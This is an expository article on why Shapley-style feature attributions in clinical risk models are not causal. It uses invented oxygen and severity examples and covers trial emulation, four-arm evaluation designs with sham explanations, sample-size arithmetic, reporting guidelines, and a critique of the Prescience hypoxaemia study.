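Caruana and colleagues also built a model of readmission within 30 days. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the six largest contributions all came from medicines given during the last stay. They included cancer drugs and ondansetron, which treats nausea caused by chemotherapy. Withholding the ondansetron would lower the predicted risk, but the patient would still have cancer and would feel sick. Caruana and colleagues point out that the model isn't causal, and they leave it to experts to work out why these medicines are associated with readmission.

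### The priest's visit

The model in which a priest's visit predicted death comes from *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (Deasy, Liò and Ercole, 2020). Deasy and colleagues trained a network on every charted event, laboratory result and fluid output from more than 21,000 intensive-care patients, without selecting variables first. Entries for resuscitation instructions and for the assignment of consent to a next of kin were also highly indicative of death.

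Families and staff call a priest because they expect the patient to die, so cancelling the visit would not change whether the patient dies. Deasy and colleagues call all three events tautologies, which a clinician could ignore in favour of the next most important events. That is right for the priest's visit but less clearly right for the instruction not to resuscitate, which also reflects an expectation of death but changes what staff do if the heart stops. Two entries can therefore predict death equally well even if only one of them can affect it.

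Missing entries can also reflect what doctors expect. In the pneumonia data, the predicted risk was lower for patients without a measurement of blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors typically don't order the test for patients who look healthy. Skipping the test in a sick patient would lower the predicted risk without improving the patient's chances.

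### When a helpful treatment raises the forecast

An attribution can give the wrong direction for a treatment's effect. In an invented example, half of 1,000 patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors give oxygen to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and oxygen lowers the risk of death in both groups.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, with oxygen | 400 | 120 | 30% |
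| Severe, without oxygen | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, with oxygen | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, without oxygen | 400 | 40 | 10% |

A model whose only input is whether a patient receives oxygen predicts a 25% risk of death for patients on oxygen (125 deaths among 500 patients) and 16% for those not on it (80 among 500). The average prediction is 20.5%, so for a patient on oxygen, the display shows oxygen contributing +4.5 points. But oxygen lowers the risk by 10 points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones, or 7.5 points on average.

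The problem with the +4.5 is confounding, meaning that another factor, here severity, affects both who gets the treatment and who dies. The +4.5 isn't a perturbation artefact. With a single feature, marginal and conditional replacement give the same result, and both forecasts match the death rates of real patients.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) used a display with the same problem. Clinicians in Wisconsin and Chicago saw several explanations of a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. In the paper's example, the oxygen concentration delivered 25.8 hours after admission had an attribution 4.5 standard deviations above the average for all other features and times. A counterfactual explanation brought the forecast below the high-risk threshold by lowering the heart rate, breathing rate and delivered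 oxygen and raising the blood pressure.

This is a reasonable description, because a healthier patient would have a slower pulse and need less oxygen, but following it as advice would mean turning down the oxygen of someone who is breathing fast. Brown and colleagues asked the clinicians which features indicated a high risk, not what they would do about them, so the study doesn't show that anyone would have made that mistake. The predicted outcome, transfer to intensive care, is also a decision by staff. If a hospital transfers everyone who needs more than a certain amount of oxygen, delivered oxygen will predict the outcome partly because of that rule.

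Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. In the hospital cohort in *Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Dynamic Monitoring of Disease Prognostic Risk*, many patients died without invasive ventilation, probably because most of those who died were older adults who were not eligible for it. Ventilation can therefore indicate both that a patient is very ill and that doctors thought the patient fit enough to benefit. The sign of the attribution for ventilation could depend on which of the two matters more in the data.

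### Build causal knowledge into the Shapley value

The versions of Shapley values that build in causal knowledge take it from a causal diagram, a drawing with arrows from causes to their effects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change how the calculation fills in missing features. The forecast when only the features in $S$ are known becomes

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\mathbf{X}) \mid do(\mathbf{X}_S = \mathbf{x}_S)\right]$$

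Here $f$ is the model, $\mathbf{X}$ is the full set of features, and $\mathbf{x}_S$ contains the patient's values for the known features. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $do$ means that someone sets the known features to these values instead of observing them. The missing features then take the values they would have after that intervention.

Suppose a second model uses both severity and oxygen and predicts the death rates in the table. Its forecast for a severe patient on oxygen is 30%, which is 9.5 points above the average, and those points have to be divided between the two features. The correct diagram has an arrow from severity to oxygen. Giving someone oxygen doesn't change how ill they were on arrival, so when only oxygen is known, half of the stand-ins are severe and the forecast averages 17.5%. But making someone severely ill would change their chance of getting oxygen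 to 80%, so when only severity is known, the forecast averages 32%.

| Method | Only oxygen known | Only severity known | Credit to oxygen | Credit to severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 17.5 | 35 | −4 | +13.5 |
| Conditional replacement | 25 | 32 | +1.25 | +8.25 |
| Causal, correct arrow | 17.5 | 32 | −2.5 | +12 |
| Asymmetric, severity first | 25 | 32 | −2 | +11.5 |
| Causal, arrow reversed | 25 | 35 | −0.25 | +9.75 |
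| Asymmetric, oxygen first | 25 | 32 | +4.5 | +5 |

Heskes and colleagues' method can also split each share into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other features. Severity's share of +12 combines a direct effect of +13.5 and an indirect effect of −1.5. The indirect effect is negative because severely ill patients get oxygen more often, and oxygen lowers the forecast.

Asymmetric Shapley values keep conditional replacement but average only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. They no longer guarantee equal shares to features with identical contributions. In an experiment with a model of income based on census data, *Asymmetric Shapley values* placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features in the causal order. Sex went from a fairly small share to the largest, because it predicts features such as marital status, occupation and working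 hours. On a ward, the same method could shift credit from vital signs to age, which the Toronto clinicians would not have wanted.

The asymmetric method can use partial knowledge, for example that a single feature comes before all the others. This is useful because developers rarely know the full causal diagram for a dataset with hundreds of features. Users of *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, have to put groups of features in causal order. For causal Shapley values, they also have to state which groups are subject to confounding.

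The last two rows of the table show what happens if the user reverses the causal order of severity and oxygen, perhaps because the hospital recorded severity only after starting oxygen. The causal version then gives oxygen an attribution near zero. The asymmetric version gives it +4.5, the same misleading number as the model that lacked severity as an input.

Data on the features alone may not show that a causal diagram is wrong. Heskes and colleagues constructed four diagrams that give two features the same joint distribution but lead to different attributions. In one example, a model predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea and ignores obesity. If obesity and apnoea each worsen the other, causal Shapley values attribute part of the prediction to obesity. If a genetic predisposition causes both, they attribute none of it to obesity. Asymmetric Shapley values are the same in both cases.

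Asymmetric shares can also change when the user adds an arrow that makes no difference to the data. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent signs is present, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each sign gets ¼ under both the asymmetric and causal methods. If the user adds an arrow of zero strength from the first sign to the second, the asymmetric shares become 0 and ½, while the causal shares stay at ¼.

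Even with a perfect diagram, causal Shapley values describe a feature's effect on the forecast, not on the patient. For the model that sees only oxygen, they still give +4.5, because giving a patient oxygen makes that model predict 25%. No row in the table gives −10, the real effect of oxygen in severe patients. Switching oxygen off in the two-feature model does give that number, since the model predicts 30% with oxygen and 40% without. But this works only because the example has no other confounders, which a hospital can't assume about its own model.

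### Sort the features with a causal diagram

A causal diagram is useful as a quick first test of what a highlighted feature could mean. Clinicians who know the ward work out what causes the value of each feature that might appear on the screen and what that value affects.

| Place in the diagram | Example | What changing it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause that treatment can change | Very low potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm | Could help |
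| Cause that nobody can change | Age | Not possible |
| Sign of the illness | NT-proBNP | Helps only if the treatment also improves the illness |
| Treatment for the illness | Oxygen | Could have the opposite effect to the one the attribution suggests |
| Record of what people expect | Priest's visit, blood test not ordered | Nothing, unless it changes the care |

A feature can belong in more than one row. A coma score measured under sedation reflects both the illness and the drugs, so the clinicians need to know when staff recorded each value and which treatments the patient was receiving at the time.

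The diagram also shows what a later analysis should adjust for. To estimate the effect of oxygen, one would compare patients who were equally ill before it started. Adjusting for their oxygen saturation an hour afterwards would hide some of the benefit, because oxygen helps by raising saturation.

This test can rule out a causal reading, as it does for the priest's visit, but it can't confirm one, because an arrow that every doctor on the ward would draw in the causal diagram may still be wrong. Where clinicians disagree about an arrow, the analysts can check whether the conclusion changes between the two diagrams.

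### Check treatments whose effects are known

SHAP's own documentation warns against causal readings. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg (who introduced SHAP) and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew every feature's true effect and could compare it with the SHAP values.

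Customers who reported more software bugs had higher forecasts of renewal, although reporting a bug had no effect and encountering one made renewal less likely. Keen customers used the product more and reported more bugs. Discounts had a small positive effect on renewal but lowered the forecast, because they went mostly to customers with little need for the product. This is the same problem as with oxygen, since the people most likely to leave got the most help to stay. SHAP showed the correct effect for the state of the economy, which was unrelated to the other features and to any unmeasured factors.

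A hospital can also check attributions against treatments that randomised trials have tested. From the model's features, it picks some treatments known to reduce the risk of the outcome in patients like its own and some known to make no difference, then looks at their attributions in patients who received them. If a drug that saves lives usually raises the predicted risk of death, its attribution reflects how ill the recipients were, and the other treatments highlighted in the display probably have the same problem. Asthma served as this kind of check in the 1990s, because doctors already knew that it makes pneumonia more dangerous.

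Failing this check is more informative than passing it. Doctors may give one drug to nearly everyone and reserve another for the sickest patients, so a correct sign for the first drug doesn't show that the sign for the second is correct. A correct sign can also be due to luck, which is a plausible explanation when there are only two or three known treatments.

### Emulate a trial in the records

If the diagram leaves room for a causal effect, the next step is to estimate it from existing records. In target trial emulation, analysts write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as the records allow. For oxygen, the protocol might be:

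1. Include adults admitted with pneumonia who have a given range of oxygen saturation and are not yet on oxygen.
2. Compare starting oxygen within an hour with not starting it unless the saturation falls further.
3. Begin counting at the moment a patient meets the criteria, for both groups.
4. Count deaths from any cause within 28 days.
5. Adjust for everything recorded before that moment that affected both the choice of treatment and the risk of death.

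In the invented example, severity is the only thing to adjust for. Half of the patients are severe, so if everyone got oxygen, the death rate would be the average of 30% and 5%, or 17.5%. If nobody did, it would be the average of 40% and 10%, or 25%. The correct effect of oxygen is therefore −7.5 points, not the +9 from the raw comparison.

When there are many confounders, analysts can use double machine learning, which Dillon and colleagues recommend. One model predicts who gets oxygen from the confounders, and another predicts who dies from the same information. The analysts then test whether patients who got more oxygen than predicted also died less often than predicted. Among severe patients, the predicted chance of oxygen is 80% and the predicted death rate is 32%. Those who got oxygen were 20 points above the predicted chance of oxygen, and their death rate was 2 points below the predicted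 rate. Those who didn't were 80 points below the predicted chance, and their death rate was 8 points above the predicted rate. Both comparisons imply an effect of −10 points on the death rate. The same calculation gives −5 for mild cases, and combining the groups gives −7.5.

In the subscription example, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect, although SHAP had given it a positive one. The method worked because the data included everything that influenced the advertising. But doctors' impressions often influence treatment without appearing in any field of the hospital record.

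Partial adjustment may help less than one would expect. Suppose the records contain a yes-or-no severity score that is right for 80% of patients. Among patients recorded as severe, 28.5% die with oxygen and 25% without; among those recorded as mild, 17.5% die with oxygen and 11.8% without. Adjusting for this score reduces oxygen's apparent harm only from 9 percentage points to 4.6. An emulation therefore needs the control treatments too, because if it can't reproduce the known effect of a well-tested drug, its estimate for an untested one shouldn't be trusted.

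The third step of the protocol prevents a different error. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 die on the first day. Half of the 900 survivors start a useless drug on the second day, and 10% of survivors die later whether or not they take it. If analysts count deaths from admission and classify everyone who received the drug as "treated", 45 of 450 treated patients die (10%), compared with 145 of 550 untreated patients (26%). The drug looks effective only because patients had to survive the first day to receive it.

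Even a careful emulation needs similar patients who received different treatments. If doctors give oxygen to every severe patient, the records can't show how severe patients do without it. In the example, 100 severe patients didn't get oxygen, but with real data an analyst would have to ask why. If they were frail people whom doctors had decided not to treat aggressively, as with ventilation in the hospital cohort, oxygen would look more effective than it is.

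### Randomise the action

A randomised trial removes the need to measure every confounder, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Caruana and colleagues note that it usually isn't ethical to change or randomise care just to collect better data. No doctor would withhold oxygen from a severely breathless patient to test an attribution. But a trial could compare two target ranges for oxygen saturation where experts disagree about which is better. It would measure the effect of choosing one target over the other, not the effect of oxygen itself.

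The trial also has to specify an action, because many features can change in more than one way. In a patient with pneumonia, an effective antibiotic could slow breathing, but so could an opioid, as in the earlier example. "Lowering the breathing rate" therefore has no single effect that a trial could measure.

A hospital could test a highlight directly by enrolling heart-failure patients who have iron deficiency and whose display highlights a low haemoglobin, then randomly assigning them to iron treatment or usual care. Doctors in both groups would see the same display, so a difference in outcomes would come from the treatment. The trial could also include patients with equally low haemoglobin but no highlight. If iron helps them just as much, doctors can choose the treatment from the haemoglobin value without the highlight.

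Such trials are large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 25% to 17.5%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial needs about 460 patients in each group. Testing whether the benefit differs between patients for whom the feature was highlighted and other patients takes about four times as many in total, even if that difference is as large as the treatment effect itself. A hospital won't run a trial for every feature on a screen, so for most features it will have to rely on existing trials of the treatment, and the attribution is then not part of the evidence.

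### Why an average doesn't settle one patient's case

In the invented example, oxygen lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones, so the average of 7.5 is not the effect for any patient. Real patients differ in many more ways. High concentrations of oxygen can cause some people with chronic lung disease to retain dangerous amounts of carbon dioxide, and a trial that included few of them could still show a clear benefit overall.

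Dividing the patients into smaller groups helps, but even a perfect trial within one group can't determine how many patients oxygen saves and how many it kills. Each patient either gets oxygen or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes in the same person. Among severe patients, 40% die without oxygen and 30% die with it. Oxygen might save 10 in every 100 and kill nobody, or save 25 and kill 15, and the death rates would be the same. From these rates alone, the share it saves could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, and the share it kills anywhere from 0 to 30%. Medical knowledge may make the extreme figures implausible.

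For a symptom that comes and goes, such as breathlessness in a stable chronic illness, a clinician can better estimate which of two treatments works better for a particular patient by alternating them in random order and comparing the periods. This requires a treatment whose effects wear off quickly and an illness that stays much the same between periods. Neither condition reliably holds when a patient's deterioration alert has just gone off, so the clinician has to base the treatment decision on trial results in similar patients and their own bedside findings.

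## Designing a trial that isolates the effect of the explanation

An attribution can be true of both the model and the patient without improving clinicians' decisions, so testing whether it helps requires an experiment with clinicians. Comparing clinicians who have no AI with clinicians who see a forecast and its explanation doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because any difference between the groups could come from the forecast alone.

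In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested an AI's recommendations with and without explanations. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. When doctors saw the AI's suggested doses and the five features behind them, their fluid doses differed from unaided doses for the same patients by an average of 85 ml an hour. When other doctors saw the suggested doses without the features, the average difference was 90 ml an hour. Without this second group, readers could have attributed the 85 ml difference to the explanation.

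### Four arms

A trial needs four arms to separate the effects: no AI, the prediction alone, the prediction with its attribution, and the prediction with a sham explanation, which looks real but carries no information about the model. In a hypothetical trial, clinicians read patient records and decide whether to call the emergency team, and the model's prediction is right in 75% of cases. Results in every arm can be split by whether the prediction was right. This includes the no-AI arm, because the model also ran on those cases without the clinicians seeing its output.

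| Arm | Correct decisions when the forecast is right | Correct decisions when it is wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 64% | 73% |
| Prediction alone | 84% | 52% | 76% |
| Prediction with attribution | 88% | 40% | 76% |
| Prediction with sham | 86% | 46% | 76% |

Each comparison answers a different question:

- Prediction alone against no AI gives the effect of the forecast: 8 points better when it is right and 12 worse when it is wrong.
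- Attribution against prediction alone gives the effect of adding the display: 4 points better and 12 worse.
- Sham against prediction alone gives the effect of seeing anything that looks like an explanation: 2 points better and 6 worse.
- Attribution against sham gives the effect of the content: again 2 points better and 6 worse.

A hospital deciding whether to turn on the display needs to know how it compares with showing the prediction alone. The comparison with the sham matters more to a developer, because it shows whether clinicians respond to the content of the attributions. Here, half of the display's effect would occur with any list of features.

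To isolate the effect of an explanation, a trial needs to compare the same recommendation with and without it. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Experts had scored each drug from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best choice). Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without a recommendation and 0.262 when a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation. This fall was statistically significant, but it combines the harm from the recommendation with any harm from the explanation. Wrong recommendations without an explanation lowered the score to 0.298. The remaining gap of 0.036 was not significant, and it is about half the smallest difference the study was large enough to detect reliably. The study therefore leaves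 open whether the explanation itself did any harm.

### Making a sham

The sham explanation in the antidepressant study was a sentence stating that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes. This controls for the presence of an explanation, but the sentence is shorter than a feature list and gives the clinician nothing to check against the record.

A real explanation borrowed from another case is a closer match. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with written explanations of a model's predictions. Participants' accuracy was 45.0% without the text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the borrowed text. Confidence was slightly higher with either text, although the rise for the borrowed text just missed statistical significance. All participants also saw SHAP values, so the experiment measured the effect of adding text, not the effect of the attributions.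 With 240 decisions for each kind of text, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 percentage points or more.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, shuffled the contributions among the features. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be medically plausible. This check makes the sham explanation misleading, so a comparison with it measures both the harm of a bad explanation and the benefit of a good one.

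A sham explanation can make people perform worse even if it wasn't designed to mislead them. In an image experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the sham was a heatmap of whatever naturally catches the eye, computed without the classifier. Participants who saw it were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than those who saw no explanation. A real explanation could therefore outperform such a sham without being useful, and only comparison with the prediction-alone arm would reveal this. Shams can also increase trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Even random highlights made them trust the machine's predictions more, though real highlights had a larger effect.

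For a ward alert, a reasonable sham explanation keeps the layout, the number of lines and the patient's values, but picks the features at random, each as often as it appears in real displays. Some sham lists will overlap with the real list by chance. Investigators should keep these lists, because removing them would make the sham misleading.

### Include wrong predictions at a known rate

*When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021), a letter about the antidepressant study, points out that even the best models will sometimes be wrong, so clinicians must be able to recognise and reject incorrect predictions. A trial can measure this ability only if some of its predictions are wrong and the investigators know which ones.

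Pooling results from right and wrong recommendations can hide an effect. Jacobs and colleagues included one wrong recommendation for every two right ones. Clinicians scored 0.356 across all recommendations, almost the same as their unaided score of 0.357. They scored 0.384 with right recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones, but only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant.

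A high share of correct predictions can even make a harmful attribution look beneficial. In the invented trial, the attribution raises clinicians' accuracy by 4 points when the prediction is right and lowers it by 12 when it is wrong, so the two effects cancel out if 75% of predictions are right. If 95% were right, the same clinicians would gain 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 12 = 3.2 points overall. The display would appear to work, although clinicians decide correctly on only 40% of the model's errors with the attribution, compared with 52% without it.

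A hospital might accept that trade if all mistakes were equally harmful, but missing a deteriorating patient usually does more harm than making an unnecessary visit. The trial should therefore also report missed deteriorations and false alarms separately. Each hospital can then redo the calculation using its own model's error rate and its own judgment of how harmful each kind of mistake is.

The wrong predictions should be real errors of the model under test. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) rejected training a worse model, because its errors and explanations would not be realistic for a tool that anyone would use. A trial usually has to include more errors than clinicians would meet on the ward. They may notice and become wary, which would make over-reliance look rarer than it is. Jacobs and colleagues labelled every recommendation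 as coming from a different model, so that participants wouldn't form a view of any one model's accuracy. But this also meant that participants couldn't learn when to trust the tool, which they might do on a ward.

### Rank the outcomes before the trial starts

A trial can measure many things, and an explanation may improve some while worsening others. The investigators should name the main outcome in advance, as high on this list as the setting allows:

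1. Patient outcomes, such as deaths, are the reason for having an alert. They require live use and very large numbers, because an explanation can affect patients only through the few decisions it changes.
2. Correctness of the decision needs a reference answer, from an expert panel or from what later happened to the patient. Sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, so Nagendran and colleagues measured how far the doses moved. This shows influence, not improvement.
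3. Appropriate change of decision means moving from a wrong decision to a right one, or keeping a right one when the forecast is wrong. Measuring it requires a decision before and after the clinician sees the forecast. But committing to an answer first may make people less inclined to follow the AI.
4. Time taken is a cost, and can help explain a benefit if clinicians simply looked at the record for longer. In the sepsis study, doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every arm.
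5. Acceptance of advice counts agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right.
6. Stated trust is the weakest measure, because it may bear no relation to what clinicians do.

The sepsis study found no correlation between how useful doctors rated the explanations and how closely they followed the explained suggestions. In the antidepressant study, clinicians more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful, yet those extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, against 34% for those with no familiarity. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch. Actionable explanations improved performance, but a survey alone might have shown no advantage over empty ones. Trust is still a common outcome. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková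 and colleagues, 2025), which covers 82 user studies, notes that most papers concentrate on understanding, trust and performance.

Clinicians can accept more forecasts yet make fewer correct decisions. Suppose the clinicians in the invented trial move to a hospital where the forecast is right in only 60% of cases. With the prediction alone, they follow 84% of right forecasts and 48% of wrong ones, so acceptance is 0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 48% ≈ 70%, and 71% of their decisions are correct. With the attribution, they follow 88% of right forecasts and 60% of wrong ones. Acceptance rises to 77%, which a supplier could truthfully advertise, but correct decisions fall to 69%.

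*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) therefore measures over-reliance separately, as the share of incorrect recommendations that people follow. Here, adding the attribution raises that share from 48% to 60%. Some of these people would have made the same mistake without the AI. In the no-AI arm, where nobody saw the forecast, 36% of decisions still matched the wrong forecast, so the forecast accounts for 12 of the 60 points and the attribution for another 12.

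Combined scores can also hide such trade-offs. He and colleagues compared real and faulty explanations using a benefit score that mixed accuracy and confidence, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score reflects better dosing or greater certainty.

### How many clinicians

Suppose a trial aims to detect a rise in correct decisions from 73% to 76%. With an 80% chance of detecting it and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions per arm is

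$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.197 + 0.182)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}300$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares of correct decisions. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a difference. Halving the difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ roughly quadruples the required sample size.

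But decisions by the same clinician aren't independent, because some clinicians are better than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from lasting differences between clinicians. If it is 0.05 and each clinician makes eight decisions, the trial needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35 times as many decisions. That is about 4,470 decisions per arm, which requires 560 clinicians per arm, or 2,240 for all four arms.

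Few studies come close to the sample size needed to detect a small effect. For example, *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* set a minimum of 23 people per group by assuming an effect of 0.85 standard deviations, whereas a rise from 73% to 76% is about 0.07 standard deviations.

Harm on wrong forecasts can be easier to detect than a small overall benefit. If two of the eight forecasts are wrong, detecting the 12-point loss in the invented trial takes about 140 clinicians per arm. Detecting the 6-point gap between the attribution and the sham again takes about 560 per arm.

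A trial needs fewer clinicians if each of them works in every arm, on different cases. Differences in skill between clinicians then mostly cancel out, and the factor of 1.35 falls to 0.95 if the explanation affects everyone about equally. With two cases per arm, the trial needs about 1,570 clinicians in total instead of 2,240. With eight cases per arm, it needs about 390, compared with 1,060 if each clinician worked on 32 cases in a single arm.

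When the same clinicians work in several arms, what they see in one arm can carry over to the next. A clinician who has seen several attributions may start checking the same features in cases without them, which would make the explanation look less useful. A strange sham explanation could also destroy clinicians' trust in the real ones that follow. Randomising the order spreads these effects across the arms but doesn't remove them, so the analysts should also compare the arms using only each clinician's first cases. If carry-over from the sham seems likely, a separate group of clinicians can review the cases that include it.

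In the study by He and colleagues, eight clinicians dosed the same patients in three rounds, always in the same order: without AI, with the suggested dose, and with the dose and explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. Because the explanation came last, any benefit from practice or from remembering the cases would count in its favour. Nagendran and colleagues varied the order and showed each patient to different doctors in different arms.

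The number of cases also matters. The antidepressant study used five invented patients, repeated under different names and ages, and the sepsis study used 24 real ones. Adding clinicians makes the estimate for those cases more precise, but it can't show whether the result holds for other patients.

### Vignettes, simulation and live use

Written cases, or vignettes, suit the full four-arm trial best. Investigators can choose which predictions are wrong, show every clinician the same information and use sham explanations without endangering anyone. However, participants can't examine the patient or watch a treatment take effect, as Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge. A simulated ward adds interruptions, colleagues and time pressure, and investigators can still plant errors. But each session takes longer, so fewer clinicians can take part.

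In live use, planting errors or showing sham attributions would be hard to justify because decisions affect real patients. That leaves two arms to compare, the prediction alone and the prediction with its attribution. Randomising whole wards makes clinicians in one arm less likely to pick up habits from the other, but it requires many wards.

Live use also makes it harder to tell which forecasts were wrong. If an alert correctly warns of deterioration and the team prevents it, the record looks the same as after a false alarm. A panel that reviews the cases without knowing which trial arm each came from can help.

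### What the reporting guidelines require

Two guidelines cover published evaluations of clinical AI, and neither requires a trial to isolate the effect of an explanation. CONSORT-AI applies to randomised trials and is set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020). Investigators must specify the AI's output, explain how it contributed to decisions, and describe any analysis of the AI's errors or justify not doing one. The glossary lists heatmaps as a possible output, so a trial report should mention them. But the checklist has no separate item on explanations, and a trial that compares AI plus explanation with no AI can satisfy every item.

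DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early, small-scale live evaluations, asks investigators to describe how the system presented its outputs, how often users agreed with it, why they departed from its recommendations and whether its recommendations changed their minds. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, explain that the experts left out interpretability and users' trust because neither has an accepted measure. Some of the experts also doubted that interpretability affects clinical value. The guideline makes comparison groups optional because these studies are usually too small to establish a benefit. Vasey and colleagues warn that following the guideline doesn't show that a study's methods were sound.

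Compliance with reporting guidelines varies. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that 65 randomised trials reported a median of 90% of CONSORT-AI items. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, found that 19 early evaluations of glaucoma tools covered an average of only 30% of DECIDE-AI's AI-specific items, although many of them were published before the guideline.

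## What clinicians did with explained risk scores

Isolating the effect of an explanation requires a comparison group that sees the forecast alone, but few experiments with explained forecasts include one. Prescience, an early system for the operating theatre, shows how much this comparison matters.

### Prescience and the low-oxygen events

Prescience predicts hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, during general anaesthesia. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues developed and tested it on records of 53,126 procedures from two hospitals. They counted an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower as hypoxaemia.

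The display shows how far a patient's odds of hypoxaemia are above or below normal, and which features are responsible. In one example the odds were 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplied them by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2. (Attributions that add up in log-odds multiply when converted to odds.)

Five anaesthetists then judged replayed records that the model had not trained on. In 198 tasks set before an operation, they estimated the risk of hypoxaemia at any point during it. In another 523, they estimated the risk over the next five minutes. Each anaesthetist had Prescience's forecast and explanation for about half of the tasks, and never judged the same task both with and without them. The scores below give the chance that a case with hypoxaemia received a higher estimate than a case without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

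| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

An anaesthetist who simply copied the forecast would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the anaesthetists did with the forecast and its explanation. The forecast alone could therefore account for the whole improvement. Lundberg and colleagues infer that when the anaesthetists departed from the forecast, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations evidently didn't enable them to spot the model's mistakes. Nobody saw the forecast without its explanation, so the study can't show whether the explanation made the anaesthetists' estimates better or worse.

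The claim that made Prescience attractive, that it could help anaesthetists anticipate 30% of hypoxaemic events instead of the 15% they anticipate now, rests on figures that nobody observed in an operating theatre. The 15% is an assumption about how many events doctors foresee while the saturation is still 95% or higher, and the 30% is extrapolated from the five-minute task. Presumably Lundberg and colleagues found the false-alarm rate at which unaided anaesthetists would catch 15% of events, then looked up how many the aided ones would catch at the same rate.

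They also estimate that Prescience could help US anaesthetists anticipate 2.4 million more events a year. If that is a gain of 15 percentage points, it implies about 16 million events a year, roughly one for every two of the country's 30 million operations.

The researchers also chose an unusual set of test moments, with hypoxaemia following about a third of them. Suppose aided anaesthetists catch 30% of events and raise a false alarm at 5% of other moments. Their alarms would be right 75% of the time if a third of moments precede hypoxaemia, but only about 6% of the time if one in 100 does.

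The preprint also argues that a large portion of the events may be preventable, because 20% of the risk prediction comes from drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls. This argument treats attributions as causes. One reason for caution is that the model predicts a higher risk at high concentrations of inhaled oxygen, which Lundberg and colleagues suggest could be explained by confounding.

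The improvement over unaided anaesthetists was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the p-value comes from resampling the test moments, not the anaesthetists. It is therefore good evidence that these five would do better with the aid on other records, but much weaker evidence that other anaesthetists would.

### When the forecast is wrong

Explanations that add nothing to a correct forecast could still be worth having if they helped clinicians reject wrong ones. The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, with 220 clinicians, is by far the largest study here to test this. Brown and colleagues cite it among the evidence that explanations can lead to poorer decisions when the model is wrong. The data don't establish that, because adding a feature-based explanation to a wrong recommendation did not make decisions significantly worse. It is safer to conclude that the explanations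 did not protect clinicians from wrong recommendations. Brown and colleagues also note that the study didn't explain an actual model's predictions. It therefore tested how clinicians respond to a plausible list of features rather than to the output of attribution software.

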